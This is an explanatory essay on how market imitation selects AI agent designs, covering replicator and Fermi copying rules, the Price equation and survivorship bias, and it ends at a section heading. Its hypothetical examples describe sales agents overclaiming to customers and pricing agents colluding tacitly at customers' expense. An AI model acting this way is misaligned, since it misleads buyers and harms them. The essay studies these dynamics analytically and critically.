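# Which AI agent dispositions spread when firms copy what earns money

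## What does it mean for a market to select AI agents?

An AI agent is a program that takes a goal from a person or a firm and acts on it with little supervision. Firms use agents to answer customers, set prices, bid for advertising space and trade securities. An agent's deployer is the firm or person who chooses its design, puts it to work and receives the earnings. Deployers tend to keep the designs that earn well, drop the rest and copy what seems to work for others, so over time some designs become common and others vanish. This tendency is called selection pressure. Designs also differ in their dispositions, which are stable tendencies to act in a certain way across situations, such as overstating what a product can do or undercutting every rival. A disposition that goes along with high earnings can spread through a market even if no deployer wanted it.

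Suppose twenty online shops sell the same coffee machine, and each runs a sales agent on the same language model. The agents differ only in their system prompts, the standing instructions the model reads before each conversation. One shop's prompt includes an instruction to always sound certain. When customers ask that shop's agent whether the machine will last ten years, it says yes, and in March the shop earns more than any other. In April six other owners copy the prompt with small edits. By summer most of the twenty agents promise that the machine will last ten years, though nobody has checked. The behavior spread because owners copied the prompt of the shop that earned the most, even though no owner intended to mislead anyone and no agent learned anything.

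*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) simulates such a market with twenty agents that answer arithmetic questions for pay. Each agent starts with 1,000 units of currency and earns 100 for every answer. Under one set of rules it pays a fine for each wrong answer, and under another it pays for each token (a word or piece of a word) it writes. When an agent's balance falls below zero, the program removes it and picks one of the five most profitable survivors at random. A language model then rewrites that survivor's prompt with some variation, and the program starts a new agent with the result. The agents have no information about the payment rule, no feedback and no memory, so they cannot adjust their behaviour to the market, and only the mix of prompts can change.

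### Three conditions

Pilgrim and colleagues take three conditions for selection from the biologist Richard Lewontin. Designs must differ (variation), copies must resemble their originals (heredity), and some designs must leave more copies than others because of how they perform (differential propagation).

Deployed agents differ in their prompts, models, tools and goals. In *CEO Arena* (2026), eight language models run competing companies for 500 simulated days with the same system prompt, tools and memory rules, so the main difference between the agents is the model. In practice, tools vary as well, so one shop's agent can grant a refund while another's can only pass on the request. An autobidder, software that places ad bids for an advertiser, will bid differently for the same slot if its goal is to get as many clicks as the budget allows than if it may spend only where each dollar brings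 back four.

A design can also carry a disposition that nobody wrote into it. The pricing agents in *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) have a fixed prompt that tells them to maximise long-run profit and gives the number of firms, the unit cost and the permitted price range. Each period they also see a table of the last 20 periods and two short notes they wrote the period before. The prompt doesn't mention undercutting, coordination or rivals' strategies. If an agent undercuts its rivals or keeps prices high alongside them, that tendency comes from the model and its surroundings together, and anyone who copies the whole design copies the tendency too.

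Software differs most from older kinds of business practice in its heredity. A rival who obtains a prompt can copy it exactly, and a vendor can put one agent to work for a thousand clients. In *The Coasean Singularity*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues distinguish providers that build their own models from those that customise someone else's for a particular use, and they expect buyers to choose by benchmarks and word of mouth. A popular vendor may therefore spread a design further than any imitator does. Firms that copy a rival directly often cannot see its prompt and have to guess at the design from prices, advertisements and perhaps profits, so their copies are inexact. Any change in a design as it passes between deployers, whether by accident or by experiment, counts as mutation.

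Differential copying ties the other two conditions to money. Pilgrim and colleagues included a neutral version of their experiment without it. Each round, the program removes two agents at random and replaces them with rewritten copies of randomly chosen prompts. Designs still vary and resemble their parents. The population can drift, for instance if the rewriting model tends to lengthen instructions, but earnings don't affect the direction of the drift.

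Competition alone does not satisfy this third condition. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) lists selection pressures among seven risk factors that can lead groups of AI systems into miscoordination, conflict or collusion. It notes that competitive pressure can exist even where adaptation is impossible. If long contracts tied all twenty shops to the agents they already had, the shops might compete for every customer, but the mix of designs would not change.

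### How a design spreads

An AI agent design becomes more common when firms copy it, when firms using rival designs go bankrupt, or when capital moves to firms that use it. The distinction matters because these processes depend on different quantities.

Copying can be very fast. A deployer notices that another firm earns more and copies its design. Whether a design spreads depends on relative profit, which is what a firm earns compared with the other firms the copier can observe. A design that earns little will still spread if those other firms earn less.

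Bankruptcy removes designs without adding any, so a design gains share when firms using other designs close. Survival depends on covering costs, so a firm that does this can stay in business for years even if it earns less than its rivals. The experiment with the arithmetic agents combines bankruptcy with copying. A new agent enters only when another runs out of money, and the new agent gets a top earner's prompt.

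Capital selects a design when a successful deployer expands or a fund moves money from one trading program to another, so that the same design handles more trade although nobody has imitated it. In the replicator equation, the simplest mathematical description of this process, a design's share grows in proportion to how far its profit exceeds the average. *Economy of Minds* (2026) describes a small economy in which language-model agents hold wealth and bid for the right to act. Agents that bid less than their actions bring in accumulate wealth and persist, while those that keep bidding too much become insolvent and newcomers replace them.

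These routes can favour different agents. An agent that gives up some of its own profit to ruin its rivals will appeal to a copier who ranks firms by profit, but an investor who could put the money into another industry has less reason to choose it.

Training a model is a different process from all of these. It adjusts the model's numerical weights so that its outputs score better on an objective the developer has set. Selection among deployed agents can leave every model unchanged and alter only how many copies of each design are in use. Pilgrim and colleagues ran all their agents on one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, with no further training. Hammond and colleagues compare training to the development of a single organism. They compare the choices of developers, consumers and regulators about which models to use, copy or ban to the forces that decide whether an organism survives and reproduces.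 They call both "selection pressure" and consider training the most salient form today, but they think replacing agents based on their performance after deployment could become more relevant. How closely market selection resembles natural selection in biology is disputed. Either way, a developer can test a model before release and find it honest, and the market can still fill with dishonest agents if firms copy the prompts that push the model to overclaim.

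### Firms that behave as if they maximised profit

The idea that markets select behaviour comes from economics, where the usual starting point is Armen Alchian's *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950). Alchian argued that a firm that cannot foresee the results of its actions cannot choose between them by maximising profit, because each action has a range of possible profits. The economy still sorts firms by what they actually earn. Firms with positive profits survive and those with losses disappear, whatever reasoning or luck produced the result.

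In Alchian's illustration, thousands of travellers leave Chicago on roads chosen at random, and only one road has petrol stations. An observer who knows which road has petrol can predict where the traffic will be, even if the travellers don't know. If the petrol stations move to another road, the pattern of traffic changes even though no driver changes course. Alchian then added purposeful behaviour. Firms imitate whatever successful firms seem to have in common, and they sometimes innovate by copying badly. Imitation, innovation and positive profit are his counterparts of heredity, mutation and natural selection.

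Alchian argued that to survive, a firm only has to do better than its actual competitors, just as a runner can win a slow race. He also gave luck a large role. Borrowing an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, he imagined two million Parisians tossing coins in pairs, with each pair stopping once the players were level again. After ten years of eight-hour days, about a hundred pairs would still be playing by chance alone. He held that how common a behaviour becomes depends on the probability that somebody tries it and the probability that it survives once tried. For AI agents, the first probability may matter as much as the second, because a disposition cannot spread until some combination of model and prompt produces it, however much it would earn.

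One of his remarks applies almost unchanged to deployers. Even if every businessman truthfully says that he does not adjust his workforce when wages rise, firms that happen to use less labour will have lower costs and make up more of the survivors. Likewise, if all deployers said in a survey that they wanted honest agents, we would learn little about which agents will be common in five years.

Milton Friedman drew a stronger conclusion than Alchian in a 1953 essay on method. Alchian held that surviving firms make some profit, but Friedman argued that they behave as if they maximised their returns, so economists may treat them that way. In a passage quoted by Collins (2013), in *Nelson and Winter's An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change*, he allows that a firm may really decide by habit or by chance. If the result happens to match what a rational, well-informed maximiser would do, the firm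 prospers and acquires the resources to expand. Otherwise, it tends to lose resources.

Sidney Winter examined that step in his 1964 Yale dissertation. Winter (2016) recalls in *Pursuing the Evolutionary Agenda in Economics and Management Research* that he built simple models of an industry under selection and found that Friedman's conclusion depended on several assumptions Friedman had not mentioned. He and Richard Nelson later wrote *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982), in which firms follow decision rules and routines, search for better ones, and grow or shrink with their profits.

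Collins uses the book to identify three gaps in Friedman's argument. Rules that are not the best can survive, because where an industry ends up depends on where it began. Firms may never discover the best rule. The best rule also changes with the mix of firms, because that mix is part of the environment. This last gap seems the most serious for AI agents. A pricing agent that profits by undercutting needs rivals with high prices, and few are left once every firm has copied it. Friedman's argument is also only about financial returns, so a rational maximiser could use the overconfident coffee-machine prompt, at least until customers began returning the machines.

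### Games, prices and four dispositions

Game theory is the right tool when one agent's earnings depend on what the others do, and its best-known example is the prisoner's dilemma. Fresh Economic Thinking's *How evolution opens the black box of market competition* gives a version in which two colleagues can each cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get 10 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 15 and the cooperator gets nothing. If both defect, they get 5 each. Each colleague gets more by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both get less when they both defect than when they both cooperate.

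Which behaviour spreads depends on whether the market rewards the earnings of individuals or of whole groups. Fresh Economic Thinking describes four hypothetical firms of twenty people, with 20, 15, 10 and 5 cooperators. In each mixed firm, defectors do better than cooperators, but the firm with the most cooperators produces the most in total. When the worst firm closes and the best one takes over its place in the market, the number of cooperators rises from 50 to 65 out of 80. Similarly, when a deployer runs a team of agents, the agent that looks best within the team may not be the one that makes the team profitable.

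Rival sellers face the same dilemma over prices. In a simple example, two firms make an identical product for $10 a unit, and its price is $130 minus $1 for every unit they bring to market in total.

| Outcome | Units per firm | Price | Profit per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collusive | 30 | $70 | $1,800 |
| Nash | 40 | $50 | $1,600 |
| Competitive | 60 | $10 | $0 |

The collusive outcome gives the firms the largest joint profit, at their customers' expense. It is fragile because a firm that raises its output from 30 to 45 units while the other stays at 30 earns $2,025, and the other earns $1,350. In the Nash outcome, neither firm can earn more by changing its own action alone. In the competitive, or Walrasian, outcome, the price equals the cost of producing one more unit.

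These benchmarks make it possible to define four dispositions by what an observer could measure. Hammond and colleagues warn that talking about AI systems' character traits risks anthropomorphising them, and defining the dispositions by conduct avoids most of that risk. They also note that such traits can be largely independent of an agent's goal, so two agents with the same instruction to maximise profit may differ on all four.

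Honesty is the degree to which an agent's statements match the information available to it. An observer can measure it by comparing the agent's claims about the product, the price or its own abilities with the records it had, and counting those that are false or misleading, especially when the truth would have lost the sale. An agent that repeats an error in its database is inaccurate, not dishonest.

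Aggression is the readiness to hurt rivals beyond the point where doing so raises the firm's own profit, so a price cut that makes a firm more money is ordinary competition. Suppose one of the two firms in the table raises its output from the Nash level of 40 units to 60 while the other stays at 40. The price falls to $30. The aggressor's profit drops from $1,600 to $1,200, but its rival's drops to $800, so the aggressor earns less than before and now ranks above its rival.

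Firms collude when they keep prices above the Nash outcome and respond to rivals in ways that sustain those prices. They can do this without communicating or making an agreement. A high price alone is weak evidence of collusion, since a badly tuned agent may also charge too much. A better test is to force one firm's price down and see whether the others punish the cut and later return to the old price.

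Exploitability is how much a counterpart who knows an agent's habits can take from it. If a selling agent asks $100 and always splits the difference with the buyer's first offer, a buyer who doesn't know this might offer $80 and pay $90. A buyer who knows it can offer $40 and pay $70, so the deployer gets $20 less. Shahidi and colleagues expect the incentive to exploit agents' decision rules to grow as agents take on more of the market's business, much as website owners learned to game search rankings.

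## How do imitation models predict which agents spread?

An imitation model specifies a rule for how one firm copies another and predicts how the mix of designs changes when every firm follows it. The best-known result is again the replicator equation. Biologists introduced it to describe populations of organisms, but it can also be derived from copying in a few lines.

Suppose a large market contains several types of agent. Let xᵢ be the share of firms that use type i and πᵢ the profit each of those firms makes. Occasionally, a firm using type i compares its profit with that of another firm picked at random, which uses type j with probability xⱼ. If the other firm earns more, the first firm switches to type j with probability k(πⱼ − πᵢ), where k is a constant small enough to keep the probability below 1. Otherwise, it keeps its current agent.

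Now suppose that type i earns more than type j. A share xⱼ of all firms use type j, each of them meets type i with probability xᵢ, and after such a meeting it switches with probability k(πᵢ − πⱼ). Type i therefore gains k · xᵢ · xⱼ · (πᵢ − πⱼ) from type j. If type i earns less, firms move the other way and the same expression comes out negative, so it covers both cases. The total change in xᵢ is the sum of these flows over all the other types. Since the shares add up to 1, and the shares multiplied by their profits add up to the average profit A, the sum simplifies to

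change in xᵢ = k · xᵢ · (πᵢ − A)

*On the discrete-time origins of the replicator dynamics* (Falniowski and Mertikopoulos, 2024) gives this derivation and two others, one from biological reproduction and one from a learning algorithm. All three lead to the same equation when changes are small and frequent.

Each firm compares itself with only one other firm, so none needs to know the average, which appears only when these comparisons are summed. The share xᵢ is also a factor, so a rare design spreads slowly at first because few firms come across it.

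### Why copy in proportion to the gap?

Schlag derived the proportional rule in *Why Imitate, and If So, How?* (1998). Dirk Helbing had described the same rule in 1992, according to *Riemannian game dynamics* (2016). Schlag modeled people who repeatedly choose between actions with uncertain payoffs, remember nothing from earlier rounds, and see only their own latest result and one other person's. He looked for rules that never lower a person's expected payoff, whatever the payoff probabilities. He proved that people following such a rule switch only to actions they have just seen, and that their net tendency to switch between two actions must be proportional to the difference in payoffs. Among these rules, the proportional rule raises expected payoffs as much as any other, with the least switching.

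The obvious alternative to the proportional rule is to copy anyone who did better, but this can spread the agent that earns less on average. Suppose a cautious agent earns 3 every month, while a bold one earns 10 in four months out of ten and nothing in the other six, for an average of 4. The cautious agent earns more in 60% of months, so firms switch to it more often than they switch away, and it takes over the market. Under the proportional rule, the chance of switching also depends on the size of the gap, which is 7 when the bold agent wins and 3 when it loses. If a gap of 10 makes copying certain, a firm with the cautious agent that meets a bold one switches 28% of the time, against 18% in the other direction, so the bold agent spreads.

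Bjoernerstedt and Schlag let copying rules compete with each other and found that evolution favours rules that pass Schlag's test. There is also some evidence that people copy in roughly this way. In *Imitation*, Apesteguia, Huck and Oechssler (2003) had 162 participants choose repeatedly between five actions without telling them how the payoffs were determined. The further the best payoff a participant could see exceeded their own, the more likely they were to copy the action that earned it.

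### Hard and soft bargainers

Suppose purchasing agents bargain in pairs over a prize worth 10. Two soft agents split it evenly and get 5 each. When a soft agent meets a hard one, the soft agent gives way and the hard one takes all 10. Two hard agents clash, and the delays and legal fees cost them a total of 16, which leaves them with 10 − 16 = −6, a loss of 3 each.

| | Against a hard agent | Against a soft agent |
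|---|---|---|
| A hard agent earns | −3 | 10 |
| A soft agent earns | 0 | 5 |

If a share x of the agents are hard and they meet at random, a hard agent earns −3x + 10(1 − x) = 10 − 13x on average, and a soft agent earns 5(1 − x) = 5 − 5x. Hard agents earn 5 − 8x more than soft agents, so they spread as long as x is below 5/8.

| Hard share | Hard profit | Soft profit | Average profit |
|---|---|---|---|
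| 10% | 8.70 | 4.50 | 4.92 |
| 30% | 6.10 | 3.50 | 4.28 |
| 62.5% | 1.875 | 1.875 | 1.875 |
| 80% | −0.40 | 1.00 | −0.12 |

Any market that starts with some agents of each type moves to 62.5% hard and stays there. Average profit is then 1.875, although every firm would earn 5 if all the agents were soft. When a share x of agents is hard, average profit is 5 − 8x², so each additional hard agent lowers it. Selection lowers everyone's earnings even though each firm that switches chooses a design that is earning more at the time.

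This is consistent with Schlag's result. His guarantee holds when the odds behind each action stay the same, but in the bargaining market, each switch to a hard agent makes the odds worse for everyone else. When he extended the model to games, he showed only that the rule leads to better replies to the other side's current behavior.

As long as a clash costs more than the prize, the stable share of hard agents is the prize divided by the cost of a clash. If a clash cost 40 instead of 16, only a quarter of the agents would be hard and average profit would be 3.75. If it cost 8, two hard agents would still make 1 each, and being hard would pay better against either type. Hard agents would then take over, and every firm would earn 1. Lowering the cost of a clash can therefore reduce firms' profits, because clashes may no longer cost enough to limit the spread of hard agents.

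All of this assumes that firms switch gradually. Falniowski and Mertikopoulos studied games of this kind in which all players revise their strategies at the same time, and found that strong reactions can make a stable mix unstable. Their result implies that the hard share in the bargaining market settles at 5/8 unless a profit gap of less than about 0.94 is enough to make copying certain. If it is, too many firms switch at once and the hard share keeps jumping from one side of 5/8 to the other. They also showed that in games whose stable mix is close to half and half, still stronger reactions produce chaos, where tiny differences in the starting mix lead to very different paths. Deployers can replace a prompt overnight, so large simultaneous switches seem more likely with AI agents than with factories or staff.

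### Starting points and cycles

With two types, the result depends on how each type's profit changes as it becomes more common. Traulsen and Hauert (2008), in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, set out the possibilities. If one type earns more in every mix, it takes over. If each type earns more than the other when it is rare, as with the bargainers, the market settles at a mix of both. If each earns more than the other when it is common, the winner depends on where the market starts.

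Which disposition spreads can depend on how common each one is at the start. Suppose some agents disclose their records before a deal and insist that the other side do the same, while others never disclose anything. Two open agents earn 6 each because they can agree on better terms. Two closed agents earn 4 each. An open agent and a closed one cannot agree and earn nothing. Openness spreads if more than 40% of agents start out open, and dies out if fewer do. At 30%, for example, an open agent earns 1.8 on average and a closed one earns 2.8, while at 50% an open agent earns 3 and a closed one earns 2.

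Both end states are evolutionarily stable, so a rare alternative earns less than the common design and disappears. In a fully closed market, a single firm that switched to an open agent would earn nothing, even though all the firms would be better off if they switched together. *Evolutionary game dynamics* (Hofbauer and Sigmund, 2003) calls the share a newcomer must exceed to spread the "invasion barrier". A vendor could cross a barrier too high for any single firm by moving half of its market to open agents in one update.

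With three types, the market may never settle. Suppose some agents trust what others tell them, some cheat, and some check every claim at a small cost. Cheats do better than trusting agents, and checkers do better than cheats. Once the cheats are gone, trusting agents do better than checkers because they save the cost of checking, and then cheating pays again. Hofbauer and Sigmund analyse this rock-scissors-paper structure in detail. In the symmetrical version, the market settles at an even mix if the winner of each encounter gains more than the loser loses. If the two amounts are equal, the shares repeat the same cycle for ever. If losses are larger than gains, the swings widen until each type in turn has almost the whole market. The even mix is still a Nash equilibrium, but the market moves away from it. Such a market might have mostly honest agents one year and mostly cheats the next,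 with no change in the rules or the technology.

### Small markets, the Fermi rule and mutation

The replicator equation describes a market with infinitely many firms. In a market of twenty, one switch moves a share by five percentage points, and it matters who happens to look at whom. Many models of small populations use the Fermi rule, which takes its formula from statistical physics. A firm picks another at random and copies it with probability

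1 / (1 + e^(−w × gap))

where the gap is the other firm's profit minus its own, and w measures how strongly profit affects the decision. The formula gives an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid. With w = 1, a firm copies an equal earner half the time, one that earns 3 more about 95% of the time, and one that earns 3 less about 5% of the time. With w = 0, profit has no effect at all. When w is very large, the rule becomes "copy anyone who is ahead". Unlike Schlag's rule, the Fermi rule allows for firms that sometimes copy a worse design.

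*Evolutionary dynamics, intrinsic noise and cycles of co-operation* (2010) points out that in a very large population, the Fermi rule does not lead to exactly the standard replicator equation. The net flow between two types levels off when the profit gap is large instead of growing with it. The bargainers would still settle at 5/8, because the flows in both directions are equal when profits are equal, but they would get there at a different speed.

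Chance strongly affects which designs spread. Suppose one of twenty firms adopts a new design that always earns slightly more, so that under the Fermi rule, a firm comparing the two designs has a 52.5% chance of switching from old to new and a 47.5% chance of switching from new to old. A formula in Traulsen and Hauert's review gives the new design an 11% chance of taking over the market, compared with 5% for a design that doesn't affect profit and 1.6% for one that earns less by the same small amount. If the advantage were ten times larger, the chance would rise to 63%. More than a third of such designs would still vanish, usually because the first adopters switched back before many others had copied them.

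Chance can also end a stable mix. In a finite market without mutation, one type of bargainer must eventually disappear, and copying can't bring it back. But Traulsen and Hauert report that the average time until this happens grows exponentially with the number of firms and with the strength of selection. Such a mix may therefore last only briefly among a handful of firms but practically forever among thousands.

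Mutation brings lost designs back and creates new ones. In the model of *From simultaneous to leader–follower play in direct reciprocity*, a player sometimes tries a random new strategy when updating and otherwise copies another player by the Fermi rule. *Structural power and the evolution of collective fairness in social networks* instead adds a small error to every copy, which keeps strategies from dying out by chance and lets the population explore the full range of strategies. Frequent mutation also pulls a stable mix of strategies towards the mix that mutation alone would produce.

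Rare mutations make the starting point matter less. In the market with open and closed agents, a single open agent can occasionally spread past the 40% line by luck. A single closed agent can also spread by luck, but it has to reach 60%. Over a very long period, a large market therefore spends more of its time open than closed, though the wait may be too long to matter in practice. When profit has only a weak effect on copying, a lone newcomer in a large market does better than a design that makes no difference to profit only if its dividing line is below one third. For open agents to meet that condition, two of them would have to earn more than 8 each, instead of 6.

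### Conformity, prestige and imperfect copies

Firms also copy for reasons other than profit. Copying for such reasons is one of the main subjects of cultural evolution, the theory of how habits and ideas spread between people, which Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson helped to found.

Conformist copying means giving extra weight to whatever is common. Suppose there are two designs, and a firm considers the one with share x with probability x²/(x² + (1 − x)²), so it considers a design used by 30% of firms only about 16% of the time. It then adopts the design it considers 60% of the time if that design is the more profitable one and 40% of the time if it is the less profitable one. The better design then spreads only if it already has more than 40% of the market, even though it earns more in every possible mix. *Survival of dominated strategies under imitation dynamics* (2022) proves more generally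 that a strategy that always earns less than another can survive under a wide class of copying rules that favour common strategies, and also under rules that favour rare ones. Conformity could matter a good deal for AI agents if buyers treat a vendor's popularity as a sign of quality.

Prestige-biased copying means imitating those with high standing, regardless of why they have it. A small shop might copy the sales agent of a famous retailer whose profits come from its warehouses. The agent then spreads because of the retailer's standing, and the agent's own effect on earnings could be zero or negative.

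Copies can also differ from their originals in a consistent direction. *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* (Nettle, 2020) simulated a thousand singers over twenty generations, with each new singer learning from five singers in the previous generation. In one version, singers with elaborate songs had the most prestige and attracted the most learners. But the learners forgot some of the surprising turns and replaced them with something more predictable, so songs became simpler even though selection favored elaborate ones. In another version, learners preferred simple songs and copied them without consistent error. Average song complexity fell along almost the same path in both versions, so one could not tell from the trend alone whether selection had caused it.

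The Price equation, which George Price derived while working on evolutionary theory in London, separates the two causes. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, writes it as

change in average z = Cov(w, z) + E(w · Δz)

where z is a trait, w is the number of copies a design leaves compared with the average, and Δz is the difference between a copy and its original. The covariance is the selection term. It is positive when designs with more of the trait leave more copies. The other term, E(w · Δz), is the average change in transmission, with more weight on the designs that leave more copies.

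Suppose four sales agents overclaim in 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of their conversations, an average of 25%. In the next round, the most honest agent leaves no copies, the middle two leave one each, and the worst leaves two. If the copies were exact, the average would rise to 32.5%, so the selection term is +7.5 points. But if whoever makes the copies adds a warning about false claims to each prompt, and this lowers overclaiming by 10 points, the average falls to 22.5%, which is less than before even though the market rewarded overclaiming.

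Gardner stresses that the equation defines the parts of a change and does not predict it. Calculating the terms requires knowing who copied whom and how the copies turned out, and both terms may change in the next round. The equation is still useful for AI agents because their transmission term can range from zero to very large. An exact copy of a prompt, run on the same model, adds nothing to this term. In the simulated market of Pilgrim and colleagues, a language model rewrote every prompt it passed on, so any consistent bias in its rewriting would appear in the transmission term. When a vendor replaces the model behind a thousand agents, their dispositions may all shift at once without any selection.

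### When the assumptions fail

To copy what earns money, firms need to see what others earn. Grujić and Lenaerts (2020), in *Do people imitate when making decisions?*, tested the effect of this information on 144 people who played a repeated prisoner's dilemma against four neighbours. Some saw their neighbours' choices and earnings, and others saw only the choices. Average cooperation was about the same in both groups. But the players who saw earnings copied more successful neighbours, especially when the gap in earnings was large, and their behaviour became more uniform over the 50 rounds, while the other group's stayed as varied as before. Earlier experiments had found little or no imitation, so the evidence is mixed. Firms also usually see less than these players did, because company accounts rarely show what a single agent earned. A rival may notice only that sales are up and copy an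 agent that brings in customers at a loss. Even accurate profit figures may reflect luck.

The outcome also depends on whose profits a firm can see. Apesteguia and colleagues showed that whom firms copy affects the outcome more than the exact copying rule does, and that copying the best earner among direct competitors can make a market much more competitive.

Imitation models also assume that a firm that decides to copy a design copies it accurately. A firm that has to guess at a rival's prompt may reproduce the visible part of the behaviour, such as a confident tone, and miss the instruction to check the stock first. If most copies leave out the same part, the design that spreads is one that no successful firm used.

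The replicator equation lets profits depend on the mix of agents, but its usual form keeps the payoff table fixed. A new model or a new law can change the table before firms have finished adapting to the old one. Customers adapt too. *Collective dynamics of strategic classification* (Couto, Barsotti and Santos, 2025) models lenders that use algorithms to screen loan applicants. The lenders choose how strict to be, and weak applicants choose whether to improve their finances or fake them. Successful strategies spread on both sides. When strict lenders tell rejected applicants how they could qualify, the market can cycle. Lenders relax, faking increases, lenders tighten up again, and applicants go back to improving. In this model, retraining the algorithms more often can leave lenders in a market where faking by unqualified applicants prevails.

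## Does copying the top earners pick skill or luck?

A firm choosing an AI agent may look at a ranking or a vendor's success stories and copy whichever design earned the most in the last period, rather than compare itself with one rival at a time. This rule is called imitate-the-best. It works well when profits depend mainly on the design. When luck also matters, the rule favours designs whose profits vary a lot, even if those designs earn less on average.

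Suppose 200 online shops run sales agents. Half use a safe design that earns exactly 5 a month. The other half use a risky design, perhaps one that promises delivery dates the warehouse may miss. Each risky shop's monthly profit is independent of the others' and follows a bell curve with an average of 4 and a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 3. In a typical month, about 37 of the risky shops earn more than 5 and take the top 37 places in the ranking. The highest of 100 draws from a bell curve is about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, so the best risky shop earns about 4 + 2.5 × 3 = 11.5. But a shop that copies its agent can expect to earn only 4 a month, compared with 5 from the safe design.

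The more shops try the risky design, the better its best result looks, although the design itself is no better.

| Shops using the risky design | Expected profit of the best one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 8.6 |
| 100 | 11.5 |
| 1,000 | 13.7 |

*A normative theory of luck* (Liu and Tsay, 2023) summarises a 1991 model by the organisation theorist James March. In the model, firms draw their results from bell curves with different averages and spreads. As the number of competitors grows, the average matters less for who comes first, and the winner is likely to be the firm with the widest spread. A firm with a poor average therefore has a reason to gamble, since it could not win otherwise.

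Noise alone does not cause the problem. If both designs had a standard deviation of 3 and averages of 5 and 4, the top earner would have the better design about seven times out of ten. Proportional imitation would also favour the safe design in the original example.

### Failures that nobody sees

Copiers usually see only the firms that are still in business, and books and the business press concentrate on the most successful of those. Jerker Denrell argued in *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* (2003) that this makes risky practices look better than they are. A risky practice that makes no difference to performance among all the firms that tried it can seem to improve performance among the survivors. For the same reason, putting all the money into one product can look better than spreading it over several.

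The effect can mislead even a copier who ignores the top earner and compares averages. Suppose any shop that earns less than 2 in a month closes. About 25 of the hundred risky shops close, and the other 75 earn 5.3 on average. All the safe shops stay open and earn 5. Anyone who compares the remaining shops will conclude that the risky design is better.

Owners may misread failures even when they know about them. Denrell told Stanford Graduate School of Business (2004) that people tend to call a decision visionary when it turns out well and reckless when it turns out badly. If a shop with an overconfident sales agent fails, other owners may blame its owner's judgement and keep using the same prompt themselves.

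### When the second-best record means more

The highest earnings can also be a worse sign of skill than the next highest. Suppose a third of all sales agents are skilled. In steady markets, skilled agents earn 8 and the others earn 4. In volatile markets, every agent has an equal chance of earning 12 or nothing, regardless of skill. A firm that sees only earnings and copies the top earner will pick an agent that earned 12, which has a one-in-three chance of being skilled, even though any agent that earned 8 is certain to be skilled.

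Denrell and Chengwei Liu showed in 2012 that this can happen more generally when extreme results require luck. Oikofuge's *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners* describes two versions of Denrell and Liu's model. In one, each success makes the next more likely. Very skilled agents are rare and gain little from this because they succeed most of the time anyway. Moderately skilled agents are much more common, and those that got lucky early fill the top places. In the other, large random variation in results has a similar effect.

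Sales agents could easily face this kind of feedback. An agent that sells well in its first week may collect more reviews and appear higher in search results, which brings it more customers.

Liu and Tsay report an analysis of 8,297 music acts on the US Billboard chart between 1980 and 2008. After a Top 20 hit, an act's next single typically got no higher than 40 to 45. Acts that had reached only 22 to 30 had the best prospects for their next single. Oikofuge describes a study of 49,000 Swedish men that compared their scores on a military test of cognitive ability with their later earnings. Scores rose with earnings up to about 600,000 kronor (€60,000), then levelled off and dipped slightly at the very top. This fits the model, but it could also mean that the best-paid jobs reward abilities the test doesn't measure.

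### Do people copy lucky winners?

In *When Imitating Successful Others Fails*, Van Tilburg and Mahadevan (2019) asked 96 people to choose six times between a certain $1.10 and a coin toss for $2 or nothing, which pays ten cents less on average. Before choosing, some participants saw the record of a supposed earlier player who had gambled five times and won every toss, making $11.10. They gambled 2.6 times on average. Others saw the record of a player who had made the same choices but happened to lose every toss, ending up with $1.10. They gambled 1.3 times on average.

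In a second experiment, 98 people could choose whose record to look at. A third picked the highest earner and 11% the lowest, but more than half picked an average earner. So people don't always choose the top earner, at least when the stakes are this small.

In *Imitation and luck* (2007), Theo Offerman and Andrew Schotter gave participants a risky decision and let them first look at the records of people who had already made it, ranked by how well they had done. Participants could have used these records to work out the best choice, but most looked up lucky risk-takers and copied them.

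The second experiment used a takeover game. In the standard version, a company is worth between 0 and 100 to its owner, with every value equally likely, and 50% more to the bidder, who doesn't know the value. The owner accepts any bid that is at least what the company is worth to them. Someone who bids 60 buys companies worth an average of 30 to their owners and 45 to the bidder, and so loses 15 on average. But a lucky bidder at 60 can make 30, while someone who bids 20 can make at most 10. High bidders therefore fill the top of the ranking, and participants who copied them overbid even more. Offerman and Schotter also used a version in which people tend to bid too little. Copying the winners helped there, because it pushes people towards risk whether they were taking too much or too little. The published version of *Imitation and luck* (2009) concludes that imitating the best described behaviour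 well in these tasks, although it was not the best strategy in any of them.

Some brokers offer this kind of copying as a service, in which customers see a ranking of traders and can have a chosen trader's deals repeated automatically. *Copy Trading* (Apesteguia, Oechssler and Weidenholzer, 2018) recreated such a platform in a laboratory with 176 students in Heidelberg. Each student chose one of four assets and decided when to sell it. The riskiest, D, had a 4% chance in each of 40 periods of crashing to half its starting price, so holding it to the end carried about an 80% chance of a crash. Only people who enjoyed risk for its own sake should have preferred D, and an earlier choice between lotteries suggested that three of the students enjoyed risk in this way.

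Everyone then chose a second time. Eighty students simply repeated the task. Another 48 first saw a ranking of the first group's earlier choices and profits. The last 48 saw the same ranking and could also copy someone on it, which gave them whatever that person earned in the second round.

| Second round | Share choosing D |
|---|---|
| No ranking | 32.5% |
| Ranking | 47.9% |
| Ranking and copying | 65% |

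The last figure includes students who copied someone who had held D in the first round. Of the seventeen students who copied, twelve copied the top earner. In the group that could copy, 29% never looked past the first five names, so they did not see how badly D could turn out. Experience explains part of the shift, because the share choosing D also rose in the group without a ranking, from 15% in the first round.

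The students who could copy ended up with the highest average earnings, again through luck. The top earner happened to switch to a much safer asset in the second round and did well, and so did the twelve who had copied that person.

Copying is even more concentrated on real platforms. Apesteguia and colleagues found that in May 2018, the top 5% of copied traders had 61% of all copying relationships on ZuluTrade and 93% on eToro. A few traders who got lucky can therefore determine how a great deal of other people's money is invested.

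How copiers are paid also affects how much risk they take. In an experiment led by Brookins, people who saw only their peers' strategies did not imitate them. When they saw both strategies and results, they took more risk if their pay depended on doing better than others, but not otherwise. So managers whose bonuses depend on beating rivals may be more likely to pick a risky agent.

### Worthless fashions

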